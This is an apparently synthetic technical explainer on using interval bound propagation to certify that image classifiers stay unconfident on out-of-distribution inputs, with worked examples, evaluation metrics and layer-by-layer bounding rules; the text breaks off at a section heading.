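# Interval bound propagation for certified low confidence on out-of-distribution inputs

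## Why low confidence on unfamiliar inputs needs a proof

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain a neural network's output for every input in a given range, such as all images that differ from a photograph by a barely visible amount. Researchers had used it mainly to prove that small changes to a picture could not change the class a network assigned to it. But image classifiers also often give highly confident answers about pictures that belong to none of their classes. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) applied IBP to this problem. For such a picture, IBP can yield a proof that the classifier's confidence stays below a stated value under any small change to the picture.

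### Logits, softmax and confidence

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the work on this subject uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A neural network classifier passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic with constants called weights, which training has adjusted until the network classifies most labelled examples correctly. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit.

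A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits f_1 to f_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)).

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and horse, and gives some image the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5% for cat, 24.5% for dog and 9.0% for horse. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities, here 66.5%.

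The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Larger differences give higher confidence, so doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of cat to 86.7%. Confidence is lowest when all the logits are equal and every class gets the same probability, which is a third in this example and 10% with ten classes.

### Inputs that belong to no class

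A softmax classifier has no output for "none of these". A cat-and-dog classifier shown an airplane still divides 100% of its probability between cat and dog, and nothing in its training makes that division even. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the airplane may get a confident label if it contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. They also trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. The dogs largely overlapped with the cats in the network's internal representation, because training had never required it to tell the two apart.

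Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one by zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% along almost every direction leading away from the origin. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading away from the origin eventually stays in one region. From there, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the distance, which raises the softmax confidence, as doubling the logits did above. The theorem assumes only that no two classes have the same linear part in that region. It does not apply directly to images, whose values must stay between 0 and 1, but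 it shows that a standard network cannot be relied on to become less confident by itself as inputs become stranger.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. The in-distribution is the distribution of inputs on which the classifier was trained. Because the distinction depends on class, a blurred photograph of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) stress in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of detection methods.

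OOD inputs vary widely in difficulty. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near OOD because, although its hundred classes are different, its images also show single objects in the same style, and both datasets come from the same larger collection. Handwritten digits, house numbers and close-ups of textures are far OOD because they differ from the training images in both content and low-level statistics. Uniform noise is even further from the training images. The distinction between near and far is a matter of degree and depends on the classifier. For example, CIFAR-10 is near OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100.

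Low confidence is useful because a larger system can act on it. The designer sets a threshold, often one that 95% of in-distribution images pass, and the system treats anything below it as unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues give the examples of a vehicle that falls back on other sensors and a diagnostic program that asks a doctor to check. Bitterwolf and colleagues also mention moving the system into a safe state. This rule can fail in two ways. An ambiguous image from a known class can fall below the threshold and trigger a needless check, which takes time. An OOD image with high confidence passes as an ordinary case, so the system doesn't ask the doctor or switch to the other sensors.

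### Outlier exposure

The obvious remedy is to show the network some unfamiliar images during training and teach it to be unsure of them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this on a large scale. They took classifiers that already worked and trained them a little longer on two things at once: the original task, and a second collection of images for which the target was an equal probability for every class. The penalty on each image of the second collection is

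−(1/K) · (log p_1 + … + log p_K),

which is smallest when every p_k equals 1/K. In the three-class example the probabilities 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% incur a penalty of 1.41, and an even split incurs 1.10. For the CIFAR classifiers the second collection was 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge set of small pictures from the web, from which they had removed the CIFAR images.

The effect carried over to kinds of images in neither collection. With a threshold that catches 95% of OOD test images, the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged as OOD fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. A house-number classifier exposed only to natural photographs as outliers became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers instead, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD images no better than before.

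Outlier exposure is still in use. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds on it and describes the training outliers as a surrogate, because nobody has the full range of open-world OOD inputs at training time. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues suggests how much the results depend on that surrogate. It reports the AUC, the probability in percent that a random in-distribution image gets higher confidence than a random OOD image, so guessing scores 50. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure raised the AUC by 8 points on near OOD images (from 80.3 to 88.3) and by less than 4 on far ones (from 77.8 to 81.4), although the names would lead one to expect the larger gain on far images. A likely reason is that the training outliers and one of the two near test sets both came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,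 though with different classes. Resemblance to the outliers seems to have helped more than distance from the task. *BootOOD* (2025) also warns that even carefully chosen outliers may miss the fine distinctions needed to detect near OOD images.

Better outliers would ease that problem but not a second one. Outlier exposure trains for low confidence only on the training images themselves, not on the inputs close to each image.

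Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a chimpanzee from CIFAR-100. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is overconfident about it, while one trained with outlier exposure is unsure, as it should be. They then searched for changes to the photograph that would raise the second classifier's confidence, allowing each of the image's 3,072 numbers to move by at most 0.01, or two levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The altered picture still looks like the same chimpanzee, but the outlier-exposure classifier became overconfident about it.

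The chimpanzee is a typical case. In the same experiments, the outlier-exposure classifier separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers with an AUC of 97.6. After changes of at most 0.01 to the house numbers, the AUC was 3.7, meaning that an altered house number got higher confidence than a CIFAR-10 image about 96% of the time. Without outlier exposure, the classifier's AUC fell from 87.7 to 10.6, so outlier exposure did not reduce this weakness.

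More recent detectors have the same weakness. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked a range of detection scores on CIFAR-10. The average AUC of plain softmax confidence dropped to 57.8 when each pixel value could change by up to two brightness levels, and to 3.8 at eight levels. The two other scores based on the network's output did no better at eight levels. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation: training does not encourage a network to be stable around inputs unlike those it was trained on. They found that small changes shift its confidence more on OOD images than on familiar ones.

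### Attacks and certificates

The set of altered images in the chimpanzee example has a name. The l-infinity ball of radius ε around an image x contains every valid image in which no value differs from the corresponding value of x by more than ε:

{ z in [0,1]^d : |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i },

where d is the number of values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Geometrically it is a box, with one side for each value. Every value may move at once, and each may move in its own direction. With 256 brightness levels and ε = 0.01, each value has up to five settings, so the ball holds up to 5^3072 different images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Nobody can check them one at a time.

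An attack searches this ball for an image that the model classifies with high confidence. The usual method starts from a point in the ball, computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the confidence, takes a step in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Finding such an image proves that confidence is not low throughout the ball, and anyone can verify the result by testing the image. A failed search is only weak evidence that confidence is low throughout, because a better search might have succeeded.

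Failed searches are a particular problem with OOD inputs. When a network has learned to be unsure about an image, every unit in some layer may output zero. Small changes to the image then have no effect on the network's output, so the search has no gradient to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran 500 steps from each of five starting points and still had to add adversarial images found on other networks. Without these, one of the methods they compared would have looked much more robust than it was.

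The same thing has happened to published defences. ACET, a method that Hein and colleagues introduced, extends outlier exposure by attacking each outlier during training and lowering the model's confidence at the worst point found. Its confidence on the altered chimpanzee stayed low. In the 2020 experiments, its AUC under attack was 74.5 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, trained ACET again with a different network and different outliers, attacked it in more ways, and measured an AUC of 4.0. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from the stronger attacks, because they also found that ACET training sometimes produces almost no robustness. But they also tested the previously published models for ACET and a related method, ATOM, and found both far less robust than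 reported.

A certificate approaches the ball from the other side. It is a proved upper bound on the confidence over every image in the ball, including all those that no attack has tried. The two kinds of evidence bracket the quantity of interest:

highest confidence an attack has found ≤ true highest confidence in the ball ≤ certified bound.

Bitterwolf and colleagues computed such a bound on the chimpanzee image for their classifier GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), which is trained to lower the bound that IBP computes. Within a radius of 0.01, its confidence stays below 22.7% for every class, where complete uncertainty would be 10%. A system that uses GOOD and rejects images below, say, 50% confidence will therefore reject this image however someone alters it within that radius. ACET's confidence also stayed low on the altered image, but the only evidence that it stays low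 throughout that radius is that attacks failed to raise it.

A bound is sound if no input in the ball violates it. A sound bound can still be uninformative, since "at most 100%" is a sound bound on any confidence. A useful bound is also close to the true value, and its looseness is the distance between the two. If the true highest confidence around the chimpanzee were 15%, the bound of 22.7% would be loose by 7.7 percentage points. Because bounds can be loose, a certified value of 95% may mean that the ball contains an image with 95% confidence, or only that the calculation was too crude to rule one out. IBP is nearly always that crude for networks trained in the usual way. Its bounds for the outlier-exposure classifier were too high to guarantee any separation between CIFAR-10 and OOD images.

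The certificate for the chimpanzee is also narrow. It covers one photograph and the ball around it, but not a larger change, a slight rotation, or a different photograph of the same animal. A deployed system will meet images that nobody has collected, so Meinke and colleagues require a detection method to work on kinds of input that were unavailable during training. GOOD's result is somewhat encouraging, because its training outliers excluded CIFAR-100 and it could still certify an image from that collection. It is less clear how unfamiliar the chimpanzee was, since the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which covers an enormous range of nouns and may well include other chimpanzees.

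What can we prove about a classifier's confidence on inputs from distributions it wasn't trained on, and which networks allow a proof tight enough to be useful?

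## Computing the certified bound and scoring a detector by it

IBP applies interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, to a neural network. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 3 and 5, then a + b lies between 4 and 7, and a − b lies between −4 and −1. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) trace the technique to a 1958 publication. In 2018, two groups developed it into a way to train image classifiers. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) offered several ways to enclose a layer's possible outputs, some more precise and others faster. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) focused on plain intervals and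 found that a network can adapt during training until its interval bounds become tight.

Interval bound propagation bounds confidence using the same steps through the hidden layers as in proofs about the predicted class, but the final step is different.

### Bounding the hidden layers

The calculation starts from the l-infinity ball of radius ε around an image x. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the i-th value can range from

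l_i = max(x_i − ε, 0) to u_i = min(x_i + ε, 1).

Clipping the box in this way takes almost no computation and can tighten the bound a good deal. For classifiers of handwritten digits, Bitterwolf and colleagues use ε = 0.3. A black pixel has the value 0, so clipping halves its interval from [−0.3, 0.3] to [0, 0.3].

Most of the arithmetic in a network happens in affine layers. Each unit in such a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. Fully connected and convolutional layers both work this way. The weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at the upper end of its interval and every input with a negative weight sits at the lower end. It is smallest the other way round. Let W⁺ be the layer's weight matrix with the negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the same matrix with the positive entries set to zero. If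 l and u list the lower and upper ends of the inputs and b lists the biases, the bounds for the whole layer are

upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b.

Meinke and colleagues print the rule in this form. The paper on GOOD has a misprint in the second line, which uses upper ends in both terms. Code that followed the misprinted line would return "lower bounds" that the units' values can fall below.

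Gowal and colleagues compute the same bounds more cheaply. They describe each interval by its centre m = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The layer then turns them into

new centre = Wm + b,

new radius = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The bounds are the new centre plus and minus the new radius. To see that the two forms agree, take a single weight w. If w is positive, it contributes w·u = w·m + w·r to the upper bound. If w is negative, it contributes w·l = w·m − w·r. Both equal w·m + |w|·r. After clipping, the first centre is not always the image itself: for the black pixel above, it is 0.15.

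An activation function such as ReLU, the sigmoid or tanh usually follows an affine layer. These functions never decrease as their input grows, so applying them to the two ends of the input interval gives the bounds on the output. For example, a unit whose input lies between −1 and 3 has a ReLU output between 0 and 3. If the whole input interval is negative, the ReLU output is 0 for every image in the ball, and the unit adds no uncertainty to the next layer.

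Repeating these steps yields an interval for every unit in the last hidden layer.

### Bounding the confidence

Only the logits and the softmax remain. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(f_k) gives

p_k = 1 / (e^(−(f_k − f_1)) + … + e^(−(f_k − f_K))).

The quantities to bound are therefore the differences f_k − f_l.

One way to bound the difference f_k − f_l is to bound each logit separately and subtract the lower bound on f_l from the upper bound on f_k. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) defines the certified margin between classes this way. The result is sound but loose, because f_k may reach its upper bound only when a hidden unit is at the top of its interval, while f_l reaches its lower bound only when the same unit is at the bottom.

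Gowal and colleagues avoid this by folding the last layer into the difference. Both logits are weighted sums of the same hidden units h, so their difference is a weighted sum too:

f_k − f_l = (W_k − W_l)·h + b_k − b_l,

where W_k is the row of weights for class k. Applying the affine rule to this one sum gives an upper bound, U_kl. The centre and radius form shows how much folding saves. Both methods start from the same central value. Folding adds |W_k − W_l|·r to it, while separate bounds add (|W_k| + |W_l|)·r, which is never smaller. The saving is greatest when two classes give similar weights to a unit.

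With K classes there are K² differences, counting the K trivial ones for which U_kk = 0. Bitterwolf and colleagues insert all of them into the formula for p_k and take the largest result:

confidence anywhere in the ball ≤ max over k of 1 / (e^(−U_k1) + … + e^(−U_kK)).

They evaluate their classifiers with this bound and build their training loss on a looser version of it. The bound cannot exceed 100%, because the term for l = k equals 1 and the others are positive. It equals 1/K if all the U_kl are zero, which happens when the logits are equal throughout the ball. If U_kl is negative, class l gets a higher probability than class k for every image in the ball.

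### Why the bound is sound

The proof follows the calculation layer by layer. For any image in the ball, the pixel values lie within the starting intervals by definition. If the inputs of an affine layer lie within their intervals, so do its outputs, because the rule uses the largest and smallest possible value of every term in the sum. A function that never decreases preserves order, so applying it to a value and its bounds keeps the value between them. Every hidden unit therefore stays within its interval, and every difference f_k − f_l is at most U_kl. Raising a difference shrinks one term in the denominator of p_k and so raises p_k, which means that replacing all the differences with their upper bounds gives an upper bound on p_k. The maximum of these bounds over k is then an upper bound on the confidence, whichever class the network predicts.

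This argument holds however the network was trained, and whether or not x belongs to one of its classes. Training affects only how tight the bound is.

Nurlanov and colleagues also proved that IBP bounds never get tighter as ε grows, so a certificate for one radius holds for every smaller radius. A user who can tolerate at most 70% confidence, for example, can therefore search for the largest radius at which the bound stays below that value. Nurlanov and colleagues run a similar search for guarantees about the predicted class, which usually takes two to four steps.

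The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1. Parallel hardware may add the terms in a different order on each run. Careful interval code rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact value, but it may not contain the value a particular machine computes.

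Szász and colleagues exploited this gap with networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of a machine's arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. This is a serious problem if somebody may have tampered with the network. For a network trained in good faith, rounding errors are probably tiny compared with the looseness of the bound.

### A network small enough to check by hand

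Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

f1 = 2·h1 + h2

f2 = h1 + 2·h2

At x = (0.6, 0.4) the hidden units are h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0.5, which makes the logits 0.9 and 1.2. The network predicts class 2 by a logit margin of 0.3, so its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or 57.4%.

Now let both inputs change by up to ε = 0.1. Then x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x2 between 0.3 and 0.5. Clipping changes nothing, since both intervals are already inside the range from 0 to 1. The affine rule gives

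x1 − x2: from 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4,

x1 + x2 − 0.5: from 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.3 to 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.7.

The other form of the rule gives the same intervals, with centres 0.2 and 0.5 and a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for both. Neither interval contains a negative number, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.

Folding the last layer into the differences gives f2 − f1 = h2 − h1, which is at most 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, and f1 − f2 = h1 − h2, which is at most 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The bound for class 2 is 1/(1 + e^(−0.7)) = 66.8%, and the bound for class 1 is 52.5%. The larger bound is the certificate, which guarantees that no input in the ball gets a confidence above 66.8%.

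Bounding the logits separately gives a much looser bound. The highest possible f2 is 0.4 + 2·0.7 = 1.8, and the lowest possible f1 is 2·0 + 0.3 = 0.3. Their difference is 1.5, which only proves that the confidence is at most 81.8%.

In this small network we can also find the true maximum. Both ReLU units receive inputs of at least zero throughout the ball, so they pass them on unchanged, and

f2 − f1 = (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 − 0.5.

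The input x1 cancels out. The difference is largest at x2 = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, so the true highest confidence is 62.2%. The IBP bound is loose by 4.6 percentage points, and the bound from separate logits by almost 20.

The IBP bound is loose only because h1 and h2 both depend on x1. h2 reaches 0.7 only when x1 = 0.7, and h1 reaches 0 only when x1 = 0.5, so no single input does both. IBP keeps only one interval per unit and does not track this shared dependence. Its bound on f2 − f1 is therefore 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the excess of 0.2 equals the width of the interval for x1.

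Plotted in the plane, the pairs (h1, h2) that the network can produce form a tilted square with corners at (0.2, 0.3), (0.4, 0.5), (0.2, 0.7) and (0, 0.5). IBP replaces this square with the upright box around it, which has twice the area. The 66.8% bound comes from (0, 0.7), a corner of the box that lies outside the square. Each further layer encloses the image of the previous box in a new box, so the bounds tend to get looser with depth.

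The example has only one difference to bound for each class. With three or more classes, the last step can also loosen the bound, because each difference may reach its maximum at a different point. Suppose we add a third class whose logit is always 0. Class 2's lead over class 1 is greatest when h1 = 0, but its lead over class 3 is greatest when h1 = 0.4. Using both maxima at once gives a bound of 60.2%, although no point in the box of hidden values gives class 2 more than 57.4%.

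For this network, the bound on f2 − f1 is 0.5 + 2ε when ε is at least 0.1 and clipping has no effect. The certified radius for a confidence of at most 70% is therefore about 0.174. The true maximum confidence at that radius is 65.6%, so the confidence stays below 70% somewhat beyond it.

### The cost of a certificate

An ordinary forward pass multiplies by each weight matrix once. The rule with positive and negative weights needs four multiplications per layer, so De Palma and colleagues count IBP as four evaluations of the network. The centre and radius form needs two, so Gowal and colleagues describe it as about two forward passes. Methods that bound each activation by linear functions need much more computation. According to De Palma and colleagues, the number of network evaluations these methods need for the same set of bounds grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which is 3,072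 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The last layer also requires computing the K² differences. This adds little computation for ten classes, which have 100 differences, but a thousand classes have a million. Meinke and colleagues avoid this problem in ProoD by certifying a network with a single output.

IBP also takes far less computation than a strong attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues used an attack that takes 2,500 steps per image, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. That computation limited the attack to at most 1,000 images from each test set, but they computed the certified bounds for the complete test sets, the largest of which has 26,032 images.

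### From single images to a score

A certificate concerns one image. To compare detectors on whole sets of images, researchers compute the AUC over all pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image, with half a point for a tie:

AUC = 100 · (pairs in which the in-distribution image is higher + ½ · tied pairs) / (all pairs).

Meinke and colleagues define a worst-case AUC. It compares the unchanged in-distribution images with OOD images, each altered within its own ball to make the network's confidence as high as possible. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size, because that would require the true highest confidence in every ball.

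One substitute, the adversarial AUC, uses the highest confidence that an attack finds in each ball. The other, the guaranteed AUC, uses the certified upper bound. In this invented example, four in-distribution images have confidences of 98%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and three OOD images have the values below. In practice, the column of true maxima would be unknown.

| OOD image | Original | After attack | True maximum | Certified bound |
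|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| B | 40% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| C | 70% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Pairs in which the in-distribution image is higher | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Resulting AUC | 91.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 58.3 |

In the last column, all four in-distribution images exceed the bound of 55% for A, two exceed 85%, and one exceeds 95%. This gives 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 of the 12 pairs, so the guaranteed AUC is 58.3. Counting the same way gives an ordinary AUC of 91.7 for the original images and an adversarial AUC of 83.3.

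The true worst case must lie between the last two measures. The true highest confidence of each OOD image lies between what the attack found and the certified bound, and higher confidence on OOD images means a lower AUC. This reverses the order:

guaranteed AUC ≤ worst-case AUC ≤ adversarial AUC.

For image C, the attack reached 75% confidence, the true maximum was 85%, and IBP could only prove an upper bound of 95%. When the attack result and the bound are far apart, we can't tell from those two numbers alone whether the attack was weak or the bound was loose. Attacks can miss even on simple tasks. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight for which an attack taking 200 steps from each of ten starting points found no misclassified version within a radius of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found one that the network classified as a two.

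The inequality holds only if both measures are computed on the same images. Bitterwolf and colleagues used different sets of images for the two measures, so a gap of about a point between the two figures may be sampling error. Meinke and colleagues used one fixed subset of OOD images for both.

A guaranteed AUC below 50 is not necessarily a bad result, because each OOD image is scored at the most unfavourable value in its ball. For comparison, the classifiers described in section 1 fell to an AUC of 10 or less under attack. But a classifier that gave every input the same confidence would score 50 on all three measures and detect nothing, so a guaranteed AUC means little without the ordinary AUC and the accuracy.

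The credit for ties can also make an empty guarantee look like a partial one. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of exactly 100% to half of its in-distribution images, and IBP returns a bound of 100% for every OOD image. These bounds prove nothing, but half of the pairs are ties, so the guaranteed AUC is 25. Such ties do occur, because computers round. In single precision with two classes, a logit difference of about 17 already produces a confidence of exactly 1. For this reason Bitterwolf and colleagues define a conservative AUC, which gives no credit for ties:

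conservative AUC = 100 · (pairs in which the in-distribution image is higher) / (all pairs).

It assigns 0 to both the example above and the classifier with constant confidence. The two versions gave the same figures for all the models in their paper. Meinke and colleagues count only strict wins in their definition from the start.

All versions of the AUC depend only on the order of the confidences, not on their size. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a digit classifier trained with ACET separated digits from handwritten letters with an AUC of 95.9. Its average confidence on the letters was still 75%, so a system that rejected inputs with confidence below 50% would have accepted many of them.

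A deployed detector needs a single threshold. Meinke and colleagues set it so that 95% of in-distribution images pass, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD images that also pass. (Hendrycks and colleagues use the opposite convention, counting OOD images as the positives.) The guaranteed false positive rate counts an OOD image as passing unless its certified bound is below the threshold. It is at least as high as the true worst-case rate, and lower is better. The table has too few in-distribution images to illustrate a threshold that passes 95% of them, but a confidence threshold of 60% accepts all four. One of the three original OOD images also passes. The certified bounds guarantee rejection only for A, so the guaranteed rate is two thirds.

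The guaranteed false positive rate is a much more demanding measure than the guaranteed AUC. The least confident 5% of in-distribution images determine its threshold, which can be low. A certified bound of 85% counts toward the AUC for every in-distribution image with confidence above 85%, but it doesn't improve the false positive rate if the threshold is 60%. Meinke and colleagues retrained a version of GOOD for CIFAR-10 and tested it on 300 photographs of classrooms. Its guaranteed AUC was 70.6, but its guaranteed false positive rate was 100% because no photograph had a certified bound below the threshold. The model's confidence was above the threshold on 6% of the photographs without an attack and 24.7% with one, so the true worst-case rate is between 24.7% and 100%.

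## Choosing a network that intervals can pass through

A bound can be sound and still too loose to reject anything, as with GOOD's guaranteed false positive rate of 100% on the classroom photographs. The gap between the IBP bound and the true maximum depends on the network's layers and training. Each kind of layer needs both a sound interval rule and intervals narrow enough to use.

Nearly every layer has a sound rule for propagating intervals. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) uses a general result from interval analysis. If a function combines finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and standard functions such as the exponential, replacing each operation with its interval version gives an interval that contains every value the function can take on the input intervals. This holds as long as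 no divisor's interval contains zero. Practically every layer in use, including those of transformers, consists of such operations.

Tightness is the harder requirement, because interval operations ignore any dependence between their inputs, as in the small network of section 2.

### Interval rules for common layers

A convolution computes each output from a small patch of the image and uses the same weights at every position. It is an affine layer, so IBP applies the centre and radius rule by convolving the centres with the weights and the radii with the absolute values of the weights. Each output interval is exact if the inputs can vary independently. But neighbouring outputs share many of their inputs, and IBP treats them as independent in the next layer.

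Average pooling replaces a group of units by their mean, and max pooling replaces it by the largest value. Both operations never decrease when an input grows, so the rules are simple:

average pooling: from the mean of the lower ends to the mean of the upper ends,

max pooling: from the largest lower end to the largest upper end.

Neither rule can return an interval wider than the widest one it receives, but both can still be loose. Suppose two units always have the values h and 1 − h, with h anywhere between 0 and 1. Their mean is always 0.5 and their maximum lies between 0.5 and 1, but both rules return the interval from 0 to 1.

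When average pooling follows a convolution with no activation function in between, the two layers can be combined into one weighted sum. Multiplying out the weights before applying the interval rule gives slightly tighter bounds than applying the rule to each layer separately. Folding the last layer into the logit differences tightened the bounds for the same reason.

A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x), giving x + F(x). The interval rule adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends, ignoring that F(x) depends on x. If x lies between −1 and 1 and the block computes −x/2, the true sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but the rule returns −1.5 to 1.5. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) consider a block that leaves the average interval width unchanged. Adding the shortcut then doubles the width, so ten such blocks in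 a row would multiply it by 1,024. They suggest halving the weights after each residual connection to cancel the doubling.

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit:

y = a · (h − μ)/σ + b,

where a and b are learned constants, and μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over many images. In a finished network μ and σ are stored numbers, so this is an affine layer with one input per output. It multiplies the width by |a|/σ and adds no looseness of its own. The certificate does depend on the numbers being fixed. If the network recomputed μ and σ from the images it was currently processing, changing an image would also change them, and treating them as constants would be unsound. During training, Shi and colleagues compute them from the unaltered images.

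The rule from section 2 covers the sigmoid and tanh, but GELU and SiLU, two popular newer smooth activation functions, dip slightly below zero before they rise. The upper bound is still the larger of the values at the interval's ends. The lower bound is the smaller of those values, unless the interval contains the bottom of the dip, where the function's value (about −0.28 for SiLU) is the lower bound. The bounds are tighter if the code treats the function as one operation. For example, SiLU is x times the sigmoid of x. For x between −1 and 1, its true range is −0.27 to 0.73, but multiplying the interval for x by the interval for the sigmoid gives −0.73 to 0.73.

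Layer normalisation resembles batch normalisation but behaves very differently under intervals, because its mean and standard deviation are computed from the current input's values in that layer and change with the input. Interval propagation therefore has to divide one interval by another as if they were independent, although both depend on the same units. Take a layer with only two values, x1 between 2 and 4 and x2 between 0 and 1. The standard deviation and the distance of x1 from the mean are both (x1 − x2)/2, which lies between 0.5 and 2. Their ratio is always 1, but dividing the intervals gives 0.25 to 4.

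If the intervals for x1 and x2 overlapped, the standard deviation could be zero. Implementations prevent division by zero by adding a small constant to the variance, commonly 0.00001, but the rule can then multiply a value by up to 316. In a list of n numbers, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the interval can be cut off there. This gives an upper bound of exactly 1 in the example with two values. With 512 values the cap is 22.6, which is still far too wide for most purposes.

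### Attention

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, lets each part of an input draw information from the other parts. For an image, the parts are usually small square patches. The network computes three lists of numbers for each patch: a query, a key and a value. To score a pair of patches, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, then adds the products and divides the sum by √d, where d is the length of the lists. A softmax turns one patch's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the patch's output is the weighted average of the values.

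Each step of attention has a sound interval rule, but the rule loses some of the dependence between values. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. This rule lets the two factors vary independently, even though queries and keys are computed from the same image. In the extreme case where a query and a key both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, the true product x² lies between 0 and 1, but the rule returns −1 to 1.

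Products also make wide intervals wider faster than affine layers do. An affine layer with fixed weights doubles its output radius when its input radii double. The product of two intervals with centres m1 and m2 and radii r1 and r2 can lie as far as

|m1|·r2 + |m2|·r1 + r1·r2

from m1·m2, and the last term quadruples when both radii double.

The softmax weight on a patch rises with that patch's score and falls as the other scores rise. Its upper bound therefore uses the upper end of the patch's own score interval and the lower ends of all the others, and its lower bound uses the opposite ends. With d = 64 and every query and key entry between −1 and 1, each score lies between −8 and 8. For two patches, the bounds on each weight are then about 0.0000001 and 0.9999999, so the intervals no longer give any information about which patch the network attends to.

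Interval arithmetic on the final weighted average ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1. If two patches both have the value 10 and each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the true output is 10, but multiplying and adding the intervals gives 4 to 16. Code can tighten this interval by also using the fact that a weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of its values. This stops the interval from growing without limit, but it doesn't help much when the patches have very different values, since the output could then be close to any of them.

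In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) certify a transformer using a Lipschitz constant instead of intervals. This constant limits how much the output can change for a given distance between inputs. They use the l2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance), so their guarantee covers a spherical region instead of a box. Even with this method, they describe high-dimensional attention modules as a bottleneck, and they certify a variant of ShiftViT, a vision transformer that shifts features between neighbouring positions instead of using attention. Another option is to leave the large classifier out of the interval calculation, as Meinke and colleagues do in ProoD by applying intervals to a small discriminator.

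### How intervals widen in an untrained network

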